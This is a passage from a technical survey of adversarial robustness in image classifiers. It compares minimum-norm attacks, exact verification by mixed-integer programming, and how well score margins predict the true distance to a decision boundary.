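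Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these methods with ALMA and DDN, two other minimum-norm attacks. The table gives the median Euclidean perturbation, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The MNIST network had been trained to be robust.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Robust MNIST network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 5.31 (43) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
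| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 1.37 (52) |

DeepFool's median distance is about three times the smallest median found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and four times the smallest on the robust network, so its early figures for GoogLeNet and similar networks may also have been well above the true distances.

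A perturbation can meet both conditions without being the smallest. In the example with the gap g, DeepFool's perturbation (2, 0) ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it, so SuperDeepFool's projection leaves it unchanged. FAB would stop there too if it started only from the origin, but it can also restart from random points at half the best distance found. Here those points form a circle of radius 1, and FAB's steps lead to the nearer boundary point from the third of them with x₂ above 0.5. In an image with thousands of dimensions, a random restart may be much less likely to begin at a point from which FAB reaches the nearest boundary point.

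The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) starts from a misclassified input, which may be far away, and follows the boundary towards the original image. The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) enlarges the permitted radius while the predicted label is still correct and shrinks it once the label changes.

### Score scale and the number of classes

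Multiplying all scores by the same positive number does not move the decision boundary, but it can make a search for the boundary fail. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When score gaps are very large, this gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The network's accuracy under PGD was 90.2%. After they divided all scores by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a better step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling. It divides each score gap by the length of that gap's gradient, which cancels the scale.

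The difference between attacks is also large on average. Croce and Hein tested six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five Euclidean radii each. Average accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. In one case, accuracy under DeepFool was 91.4 percentage points higher than under the strongest attack. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in the Euclidean and ℓ∞ norms, so neither attack is always stronger.

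With 1,000 classes, computing every gradient difference at every step takes a lot of computation. Croce and Hein therefore describe a version of FAB that searches for the boundary with one rival class at a time, starting with the highest-scoring rivals. This version could miss the nearest boundary, as it does with example A in the three-class classifier. But with ten classes to choose from, it almost always gave better results than standard FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

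### An error bound near the boundary

None of these searches indicates how far its result is from the true distance. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound on this error for a simpler search. With two classes, it computes the gradient of the gap once, at the original input x, and follows that direction in a straight line until it first meets the boundary. Let t be the length of this path and d the true distance. Then t is at least d, and for any factor ρ between √2 and 2 there is a radius σ such that

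t/ρ ≤ d ≤ t

for every input within σ of the boundary. With more classes, the search treats each rival separately and keeps the shortest path.

The proof compares the gradient direction at x with the direction of the shortest path from x to the boundary, which meets the boundary at a right angle at a point p. If x is close enough to the boundary, the two directions differ by at most some angle α, and the boundary near p stays within βd of its tangent plane at p, where d is the length of the shortest path. A straight path along the gradient therefore travels at most (1 + β)d perpendicular to that plane before reaching the boundary, so its length is at most (1 + β)d/cos α. Choosing β = cos 2α makes this bound 2d cos α, so ρ = 2 cos α.

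The theorem assumes a smooth score function, which excludes ReLU networks, although Brau and colleagues argue that a smooth function can stand in for such a network in practice. The main difficulty is finding the radius σ, because its theoretical value depends on the smallest gradient and the largest second derivative near the boundary, which are hard to compute for a deep network. If we knew σ, the bound would be easy to use, since any input with t < σ must lie within σ of the boundary.

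Brau and colleagues instead estimated σ from data, using a slow, thorough search as a substitute for the true distance. For ρ ≈ 1.46, the estimate was 0.59 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where the average distances to the boundary were 1.33 and 0.49. The bound therefore covers mainly images unusually close to a boundary. When they attacked images within the estimated radius, using perturbations shorter than t/ρ, no attack succeeded on MNIST or on a set of traffic signs. One image in CIFAR-10 and one in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, violated the bound, so an estimated σ does not guarantee the bound.

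### Why exact computation is hard

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier changes its label anywhere within a given distance of an input. This holds for every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞. The result extends a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues about more general properties of ReLU networks.

Finding the nearest boundary point exactly is hard because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − a computes "not a" and max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b". A network built from these operations can change its label only when its input satisfies a long formula. An algorithm that could always find the nearest label change quickly could also solve the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

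Checking an upper bound is easy, because one run of the network confirms that an altered input has a new label. A lower bound requires showing that no such input exists within the claimed distance, and that problem is coNP-complete. Training for robustness is harder still, since Marro and Lombardi show that finding weights that make a network robust at even one input belongs to a class of problems that most theorists believe to be strictly harder than NP. These are worst-case results over all networks, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse.

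### Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, and a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active. The gap g from the DeepFool example has a single unit, with input z = x₂ − 0.5 and output y = max(0, z). Where the unit is inactive, the nearest boundary point is (2, 0), at distance 2. Where it is active, the nearest is (0.96, 1.28), at distance 1.6. The exact distance is the smaller of the two, 1.6. A network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of active and inactive units, which is too many to check one by one.

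Mixed-integer programming describes all the cases in a single problem. Suppose z must lie between a negative number l and a positive number m. Each unit gets an extra variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ma, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver then minimises the size of the perturbation, usually by branch and bound, subject to these constraints and to the condition that some rival class scores at least as high as the true class.

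1. Allow each a to take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem much easier, and its solution is a lower bound on the distance.
2. Choose a unit and split the problem into one branch with a = 0 and another with a = 1. Compute a lower bound for each.
3. Discard every branch whose lower bound is no smaller than the best perturbation found so far, and keep splitting the others until none remain.

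In the example, DeepFool has already found a boundary point at distance 2, so x₂ only needs to range from −2 to 2, and z from −2.5 to 1.5. With these limits, step 1 gives a lower bound of 0.89. Splitting on the only unit gives distances of 2 and 1.6 in the two branches, so the exact distance is 1.6. A good search speeds up the exact calculation because a smaller starting distance narrows the range of every unit and lets the solver discard branches earlier.

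Dedicated verifiers use the same kind of splitting but can replace the solver's lower bounds with bounds calculated layer by layer, which take less computation. They typically decide whether the label can change within a given radius. Repeating this test at the midpoint of the interval known to contain the distance to the boundary halves the interval with each answer, so ten answers reduce it to about a thousandth of its original length.

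### Searched and exact distances compared

Marro and Lombardi compared exact ℓ∞ distances with those found by search on the same networks. They used nine networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and about 2,250 test images from each data set. They computed the exact distances with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer method. The experiments took about 45,000 core-hours, even though the largest of these networks is only a twentieth the size of the small Inception network in the random-label experiments.

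The table shows how much the average distance found by search exceeded the exact average. The last row uses the smallest perturbation that any of seven searches found for each image.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| All seven combined | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool was more accurate than PGD on CIFAR-10 and less accurate on MNIST, so combining several searches is safer than choosing one. The error of the combined searches was less than one brightness level (1/255) for 98% of the CIFAR-10 images and 80% of the MNIST images. Extra computing time made little difference. A faster set of searches, which took about eight hours on a single desktop computer, had average errors of 4.7% and 2.0%.

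The combined error was also predictable, so Marro and Lombardi could correct for it. They used images with known exact distances to fit a formula that converts a searched distance into an estimate that should exceed the true distance for only 1% of images. With the slower searches, the estimate was too high for between 0.9% and 1.2% of held-out images on every network. But fitting the formula requires exact distances for each network, which limits the method to small networks.

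The results may understate the errors of searches. Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which MIPVerify did not find a proven optimum, and searches may also be less accurate on these images. The difficulty for the solver did not depend only on the number of parameters. Among networks with ordinary training, the solver failed on 44% of images for a CIFAR-10 network with 11,330 parameters, but on less than 5% for an MNIST network with 79,510.

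The errors may also not stay small on large networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's median Euclidean distance on ImageNet was more than three times SuperDeepFool's, so it was too large by far more than 22%. Brau and colleagues found that DeepFool's average Euclidean distance exceeded that of their thorough search by 29% on MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10. Because that search also gives only an upper bound on the distance, DeepFool's average must exceed the true average by at least these percentages.

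### Benchmarks without exact distances

For larger networks, the usual reference is the best result of many searches. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The reference for each image was the smallest perturbation any attack found. An attack's "optimality" score is 100% if it matches the reference on every image.

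In the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD, a version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, tied for the highest score at 92.9%. Two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%, partly because DeepFool stops early. The better implementation used only about a quarter of the permitted passes. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

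A score of 92.9% doesn't mean that the distances are 7.1% too large. The score is equivalent to

(M − average distance found)/(M − average reference distance),

where M is the largest reference distance and any longer distance counts as M. If M is 1 and the average reference distance is 0.2, a score of 92.9% corresponds to an average found distance of 0.257, which is 28% too large. The reference is also only an upper bound. If every attack misses the nearest boundary, the best of them can still score 100%.

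The software can matter as much as the method. On ImageNet in the Euclidean norm, Cinà and colleagues measured 95.9% for an implementation of APGD that used a loss based on score differences and 36.2% for one that used cross-entropy. Rankings can also differ between comparisons. DDN tied for first on CIFAR-10 here, but in the tests of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues it found larger perturbations than FAB and ALMA. The limit on passes may be one reason, because some implementations of FAB compute the gradients of the two scores separately, using two backward passes when one is enough.

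## How well the score margin predicts the true distance

Searching for the nearest boundary point can take hundreds of passes through a network for each image, while computing the score margin takes one. The margin is in arbitrary units, so it can't equal the distance, but it could still be used to identify the images closest to a boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues worked out when this is possible and tested their result on trained networks.

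### Margin consistency

Let d(x) be the input-space margin of x and s(x) its score margin. Here both are measured from the predicted class instead of the true class, so neither requires a label. A network is margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x and x′,

d(x) ≤ d(x′) exactly when s(x) ≤ s(x′).

The score margin and the true distance then rank all inputs in the same order. Even a linear classifier can fail this condition. In the three-class example, C has the largest score margin of the three labelled points but the smallest true distance.

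An input is non-robust at radius ε if d(x) ≤ ε. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every finite set of inputs and every radius ε, there is a threshold λ such that the non-robust inputs are exactly those with score s(x) ≤ λ.

- Suppose the network is margin-consistent. Among the non-robust inputs, let x₀ be the one with the largest distance, and set λ = s(x₀). An input is non-robust exactly when its distance is at most d(x₀), and by consistency this happens exactly when its score margin is at most λ. If no input is non-robust, λ = 0 works.
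- Suppose instead that x is closer to a boundary than x′ but has an equal or larger score margin. At radius d(x), only x is non-robust. Any threshold high enough to include x also includes x′, so no threshold separates them.

The second part overlooks pairs of inputs with the same distance but different score margins. Such a pair violates the definition, but both inputs are on the same side of every radius, so a threshold can still work. The equivalence therefore requires that no two inputs have exactly the same distance, which is a mild condition for real images.

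The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. To find it, we need to know how far some inputs are from the network's decision boundary, and the threshold we find applies only to that network. In the tests below, the threshold that caught 95% of the non-robust CIFAR-10 images was 1.20 for one network and 11.04 for another.

### Tests on adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, all trained to be robust in the ℓ∞ norm. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. Ordinary networks are less interesting here because nearly all their images are non-robust at the usual radii. They used the FAB attack to estimate the distance to the decision boundary for all 10,000 test images in each data set. To check these estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified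 and had an estimated distance above 8/255 with the accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

Agreement between the score margin and the true distance was measured with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. This is the share of image pairs that have the same order under both quantities, minus the share that have opposite orders. With τ = 0.75, the orders agree for 87.5% of pairs.

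Two CIFAR-10 networks had much lower correlations than the others. One was trained with MMA, the method of Ding and colleagues, and the other with DyART, from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*. The table lists them separately and includes smaller tests on ImageNet and on networks trained for robustness in the ℓ2 norm. The AUROC is the probability that a random non-robust image has a smaller score margin than a random robust one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged as non-robust when the threshold is set to detect 95% of the non-robust ones.

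| Networks | Number | Radius | τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 17 | 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 1 | 8/255 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DyART, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 1 | 8/255 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 | 6–22% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 | 25–36% |

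The highest correlation is 0.85 in the paper's detailed results and 0.86 in its text. For most of these networks, the score margin is a good guide to which images are less robust, but it is less reliable for flagging individual non-robust images. Even a threshold that misses one non-robust image in 20 wrongly flags up to a third of the robust CIFAR images. The measured distances are upper bounds found by search, so the correlations with the true distances could differ somewhat.

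The ImageNet tests used only 1,000 images per network. The only vision transformer among them, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had the lowest correlation, 0.63. One network is too few to tell whether transformers are generally less consistent, and two other transformers had correlations of 0.71 and 0.75 on CIFAR-10.

A good ranking can save a lot of computation. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images to choose a score-margin threshold, then estimated robust accuracy on the whole test set by counting the correctly labelled images above that threshold. The estimates were close for the consistent networks and poor for the two exceptions. Developers also use the score margin to choose examples for adversarial training, as *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes.

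### The two exceptions

Low robustness does not explain the weak correlations. The DyART network was the third most robust of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack, while the least robust network had a correlation of 0.75. MMA and DyART are both designed to directly enlarge distances in input space, which may weaken the correlation between these distances and the scores. But the MMA network trained for the ℓ2 norm had a correlation of 0.66, so such training does not always produce a weak correlation.

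For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict an image's distance to the decision boundary, using its feature vector as input. The network had five fully connected layers. They used 5,000 training images whose distances had been found by search, and kept 1,000 of these images for validation. The predicted distance, or "pseudo-margin", ranked the test images much better than the score margin did.

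| Network | Measure | τ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Score margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| DyART | Score margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| DyART | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The features of these networks therefore contain information about the distance that the score margin lacks. The pseudo-margin still did not predict the distance as well as the score margins of the better networks did, and it requires thousands of attacks before the first prediction.

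### Inputs that an attacker has already altered

The correlations above are for unaltered test images. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that FAB's adversarial examples had score margins far below the detection thresholds. This is expected, because FAB stops near the boundary.

An attacker can push an image far past the decision boundary into the wrong region. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) attacked 14 networks with PGD and tried to recognise the attacked images by their low softmax confidence. The AUROC was 0.37 for perturbations of 2/255 and 0.02 for 8/255, both worse than chance, because the attack made the networks very confident in the wrong class. A large score margin is therefore no evidence that an image is unaltered.

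### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

A network with a small Lipschitz constant is not necessarily margin-consistent, because the constant only limits how fast the score gap can fall, and consistency also depends on how slowly it can fall.

For example, suppose a two-class network takes a single number x and has the score gap

g(x) = max(0, x) − ¼ max(0, −x).

In a one-dimensional example, the score function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the decision boundary is at x = 0. The point x = 1 has a score margin of 1 and is at distance 1 from the boundary, while x = −2 has a score margin of 0.5 and is at distance 2. The score margin is a valid certified lower bound on the distance for both points, but the point with the smaller margin is farther from the boundary.

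If the gap always falls by at least m and at most K per unit of distance on the shortest path to the boundary, then

s(x)/K ≤ d(x) ≤ s(x)/m.

It is then certain which of two inputs is farther from the decision boundary only if their score margins differ by more than a factor of K/m. In the example, this factor is 4 and the score margins differ by a factor of 2, so the order is uncertain.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the feature layers stretch distances by about the same factor everywhere, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. They measured the distance between each image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input distance and the score margin. Both correlations fit their explanation, but neither is a direct test of it.

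The step from input to features is harder. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to microscope images of tumours and reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. But these correlations compare feature space with scores, and a linear layer connects the two, so they don't test whether the score margin predicts the distance in input space.

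*CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated political video, uses detectors that compute a feature vector for each clip and apply a linear two-class classifier. A clip keeps its label if its distance to the boundary in feature space is larger than the attack's "reach", the furthest that the attack can move the features towards the boundary. If the reach were the same for every clip, the score margin would rank their robustness perfectly. For detectors built on a robust version of CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions, the reach grew by a factor of 3.8 to 4.4 when the perturbation grew from 1 to 4 brightness levels. Because this growth is nearly proportional, the result of one attack at 1 level was enough to predict the share of clips that changed label at 4 levels to within 11 percentage points.

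### Unequal distances between class weights

The score margin is proportional to the feature distance if all pairs of weight vectors are equally far apart. To test the effect of this assumption, Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the score margin with the exact feature distance for 26 of the CIFAR networks. The correlation with the input distance rose by at most 0.04 and never fell by more than 0.01. For the MMA and DyART networks it rose only to 0.32 and 0.45, so unequal distances between weight vectors do not explain the two exceptions.

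One reason to prefer the score margin is that it avoids taking a minimum over all rival classes. This should save little computation in practice, because the distances between weight vectors are the same for every image. Once a developer has computed them, each image requires only one division per rival class.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect equal distances. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied networks that were trained further after fitting all the training examples. The features of each class converged to a single point, the class mean. Measured from their overall average, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the weight vectors aligned with them. With three classes, the weight vectors would point in directions 120 degrees apart.

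Neural collapse makes the weight distances equal. If collapse were complete, however, all training examples would also have the same score margin, so the margin couldn't rank them by their distances in input space, which could still differ. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks don't collapse completely, and that the remaining differences between an example's features and its class mean contain the information about its distance. They leave open how consistency changes as a network approaches collapse.

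The equal distances also depend on balanced classes. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simplified model of training in which the features can be chosen freely. When some classes have far more examples than others, the weight vectors of the rare classes move towards each other and can eventually coincide.

A given score gap then corresponds to a larger feature distance between two rare classes than between a rare and a common one. If the weight distances are 1 and 5, as in the three-class example, a score gap of 1 is a feature distance of 1 between the two rare classes and 0.2 between a rare and a common class. A single score threshold would flag too many examples near the boundary between rare classes, or miss too many near the other boundaries. The geometric margin avoids this problem but does not correct for unequal stretching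 by the feature layers.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have the same number of images in every class, so the tests above don't show how well the score margin works on unbalanced data. Even with balanced classes, Ngnawé and colleagues found large differences in correlation between classes for a weakly consistent network, though a consistent network had strong correlations within every class.

### Dividing the score margin by the gradient

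Dividing each score gap by the length of its gradient, as DeepFool does, gives a distance estimate that corrects for local differences in how much the network stretches the input space. This estimate requires one backward pass per rival class.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) turns this idea into a lower bound. It defines the "generalization interval" as the distance we can move from an input in a given direction before the label changes. The smallest interval over all directions is the input-space margin. For N classes, any perturbation r that changes the label of a correctly classified input satisfies

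‖r‖ ≥ (s − δ) / (√N ‖W‖ σ₁),

where s is the score margin, ‖W‖ the spectral norm of the last layer's weights, and σ₁ the largest factor by which the features stretch a very small change to the input. The number δ is an assumed limit on how far the scores depart from their linear approximation.

To derive the bound, suppose we move a distance t in some direction. Under the linear approximation, the vector of scores changes by at most t‖W‖σ₁ in length, so the absolute changes in the scores sum to at most √N t‖W‖σ₁. The approximation error adds at most δ to the change in any gap between two scores. Therefore, no other class's score can reach the top score while √N t‖W‖σ₁ + δ < s.

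The factor √N is unnecessarily large. A gap involves only two scores, so √2 is enough, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' bound for the whole network. With 1,000 classes, replacing √N with √2 makes the bound about 22 times larger. In example A, where δ = 0 because the classifier is linear, the bound rises only from 0.15 to 0.18.

The main difficulty is that δ is unknown for a deep network and has to cover every point the perturbation could pass through. If δ exceeds the score margin, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound avoids δ but requires the largest local gradient, which is also hard to compute.

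*Neural Expansion* argues that the linear approximation holds well because the predicted and actual outputs of a small MNIST network point in nearly the same direction. But both include the network's output for the unaltered image, which makes them similar even if the predicted change is wrong.

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) compare only the changes and get a much less favourable result. They tested seven image encoders (networks that output features), including convolutional networks and vision transformers. In random directions, the linear prediction was off by more than 10% after a median change of only 0.05 to 0.31 brightness levels per pixel.

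They also tested the estimate with DeepFool's first step, which is 2% longer than the estimated distance and would change every label if the approximation were exact. On four ImageNet classifiers, the step changed the labels of only 8.5% to 39.4% of the images. The median change in the score gap was 66% to 94% of the predicted change, so the estimate was usually too small, though often only slightly.

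The error could be larger for robust networks, because their boundaries are further away. Across ResNet-50 networks with increasingly strong adversarial training, the average squared change in the features per unit of perturbation fell by a factor of about 1,700, but the range of the linear approximation stayed at 0.20 to 0.23 brightness levels. The strongest training used perturbations of ℓ2 norm 5, or about 3.3 levels, far outside that range. These measurements are averages over random directions, so the score gap on the way to a boundary could stay closer to linear.

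In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the same quotient for 42 pretrained encoders, including CLIP and several vision transformers. They add to each encoder a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, then divide the score margin by the largest drop in the margin that the gradient predicts within an ℓ2 distance of 0.25. If the scores were linear, every image with a quotient above 1 would keep its label within that distance.

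The quotient clearly distinguishes robust encoders from ordinary ones. In four pairs with matching architectures, its median was 4.3 to 39.2 higher for the robust encoder. It was less reliable within one ordinary transformer. Huang and colleagues selected images with quotients between 1 and 4 whose total score drop under a 10-step PGD attack was close to the linear prediction. Of the images where the first step alone achieved that drop, 91.7% kept their label under a 200-step attack, compared with 33.3% of those where later steps were needed. They did not compare how individual images rank by score margin and by distance, so they did not test margin consistency itself.

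### Comparing whole networks by their features

Developers sometimes only need to know which of several networks is most robust. In *ROBY*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) propose a measure that uses the features of unaltered images and needs no attack. For each class, they compute the centre of its feature vectors and the average distance of those vectors from the centre. For each pair of classes, they add the two average distances and subtract the distance between the centres. A low value means the classes are compact and far apart. ROBY is the average of these values over all pairs, after rescaling.

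Across ten ordinarily trained networks, ROBY's correlation with the success rate of PGD attacks was between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the data set and norm. These are Pearson correlations across networks, so they are not comparable with the Kendall correlations across images. ROBY took about 1% of the computing time of the attacks, but it gives only one number per network, so it can't identify fragile images.

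ROBY is less convincing for comparing networks trained in different ways. Adversarial training lowered the ROBY value of a ResNet101 on CIFAR-10 only from 0.209 to 0.206, and raised the value of one of the other networks. By this measure, an adversarially trained LeNet, with a value of 0.49, would be much less robust than an ordinary ResNet101. The CIFAR-10 attacks also used steps twice as large as the permitted perturbation, so they may have been a crude measure of robustness.

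### Margins as predictors of test error

Margins can also help predict how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. This is a different question, because a network can classify unaltered images well even if all of them are close to a boundary.

Jiang and colleagues approximated the distance to the boundary at several layers by dividing the score gap by the norm of its gradient with respect to that layer's output. At the last hidden layer, this gives the exact distance to the boundary between the two classes. They summarised the distances at each layer with a few statistics, such as quartiles, and used these in a linear regression to predict the difference between training and test accuracy. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual difference on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only when the regression combined statistics from several layers.

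In *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) found that distances in input space generally do not predict test performance, but do if the search for the boundary is restricted to the directions in which the data vary most. An unrestricted search may find the nearest boundary in a direction in which natural images hardly differ. Such a boundary matters to an attacker but seldom affects ordinary test images.

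Some hidden-layer "margins" are score margins rather than distances. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) fits a linear layer to the output of each transformer block to reproduce the network's final scores, and computes the score margin from these approximate scores. These margins show how early in the network the classes become separable. Normalising each block's output first largely removes the effect of the features' size, but the margins still depend on the size of the weights.

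*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) finds that larger networks are more stable and that stability correlates with test performance, whereas traditional measures based on weight norms are largely uninformative. One of the paper's stability measures is a normalised version of the margin in the network's outputs.

*Neural Expansion* goes beyond correlation by changing the generalization intervals during training. One version of the training rewards correct labels on perturbed training images, and another rewards confident mistakes on them.

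| Training | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 85.3% |
| Rewarding correct labels on perturbed images | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| Rewarding mistakes on perturbed images | 75.2% | 77.9% |

The intervals grew slightly in the second row and shrank in the third. But the experiment does not isolate the intervals' effect, because rewarding mistakes near the training images also trains the network to mislabel similar test images.

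## What the smallest distance leaves out

The distance from an image to the nearest boundary doesn't show how far away the boundary is in other directions, so two images at the same distance can have very different chances of changing label under random noise. The minimum margin of a training set is the smallest of these distances across all its examples. Training can increase it while moving the boundary closer to most of the other examples.

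### Minimum and average margin

Suppose a two-class linear classifier without a bias has to separate three examples of class 1, all at (4, 0), from one example of class 2 at (0, −1). Two possible weight vectors give the following distances to the boundary.

| Weights | Class 1 examples | Class 2 example | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) | 3.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 3.01 |
| (1, 4) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

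If gradient descent on cross-entropy starts from zero weights, its first step is in the direction (12, 1), the sum of the examples with those of class 2 negated. This direction gives the largest average distance, counting distances on the wrong side as negative. The weights then turn towards the hard-margin solution, (1, 4), which gives the largest minimum distance, because only the examples with the smallest gaps continue to matter. As the weights turn, the minimum distance grows almost twelvefold and the average falls by two-thirds.

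Wu and Yu found the same pattern in real data. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier with the cross-entropy loss, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. A linear boundary can separate these two classes, and each image's distance to the boundary can be computed exactly. The minimum margin rose throughout training and approached that of a support vector machine. The average margin dropped sharply in the early epochs and kept falling after the training error had reached zero. It also fell on test images, but the test error never rose, so overfitting does not explain the drop.

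They then trained logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer and a CNN on all ten classes of MNIST and, separately, of CIFAR-10. The estimated minimum rose and the estimated average fell for every model except the MNIST CNN, whose average stayed between 0.94 and 1.08.

The distances for the deeper models are rough estimates from 500 random images. Wu and Yu divided each score gap by the largest gradient difference they found at 51,200 random points within a distance of 5 from the image. This radius is about 30 times the average margin they estimated for the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so points drawn evenly from the ball would mostly lie far beyond the nearest boundary. A falling estimate could mean the boundary moved closer, or only that the network became steeper far from the images.

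Wu and Yu's average also counts the distances of misclassified images as positive. The CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer gets almost half the test images wrong, so its average can fall partly because misclassified images move closer to being classified correctly. The evidence for a conflict between the two margins is therefore much stronger for the linear classifier than for the deep networks. They don't claim that the conflict is inevitable, and mention highly symmetric data as an exception.

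The smallest distance also depends on the sample size, since adding examples can lower a minimum but never raise it. If distances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest of 500 would be about 0.002 on average and the smallest of 50,000 about 0.00002, while the average distance would be about 0.5 in both cases. The minimum over 500 images is therefore probably well above the minimum over the full training set.

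### Training for a larger average

To raise the average margin, Wu and Yu add two terms to the training loss. One rewards the smallest score gap of each correctly labelled image, up to a cap, so that a few images very far from the boundary cannot dominate. The other pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality, which keeps the Lipschitz constant small and ties distances in feature space to distances in input space. The table compares ordinary training, the orthogonality penalty alone, and both terms together. The attack is PGD with a Euclidean limit of 2 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

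| Network | Training | Accuracy | Under attack | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Ordinary | 98.2% | 5.1% | 0.80 |
| | Penalty only | 96.0% | 34.1% | 1.36 |
| | Both terms | 96.0% | 38.4% | 1.41 |
| MNIST, CNN | Ordinary | 99.1% | 87.5% | 1.01 |
| | Penalty only | 99.3% | 27.0% | 1.34 |
| | Both terms | 99.3% | 97.3% | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Ordinary | 54.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
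| | Penalty only | 50.1% | 32.6% | 0.45 |
| | Both terms | 50.4% | 35.7% | 0.54 |

The orthogonality penalty accounted for most of the increase in the average margin: 0.56 of the 0.61 gained by the first network and 0.28 of the 0.37 gained by the last.

The results for the MNIST CNN look unreliable. With both terms, its accuracy under attack fell only from 97.9% to 97.3% when the limit rose from 0.5 to 2, although its estimated average margin was 1.40. The new term rewards large score gaps, which may have made PGD fail.

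On a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, accuracy at a limit of 0.4 was 28.9% after ordinary training, 47.0% after adversarial training and 50.0% with both terms. The competing method Deep Defense reached 56.4%. The main advantage of Wu and Yu's method is that it takes about as long as ordinary training, while adversarial training multiplies that time by the number of attack steps.

### Enlarging the input-space margin directly

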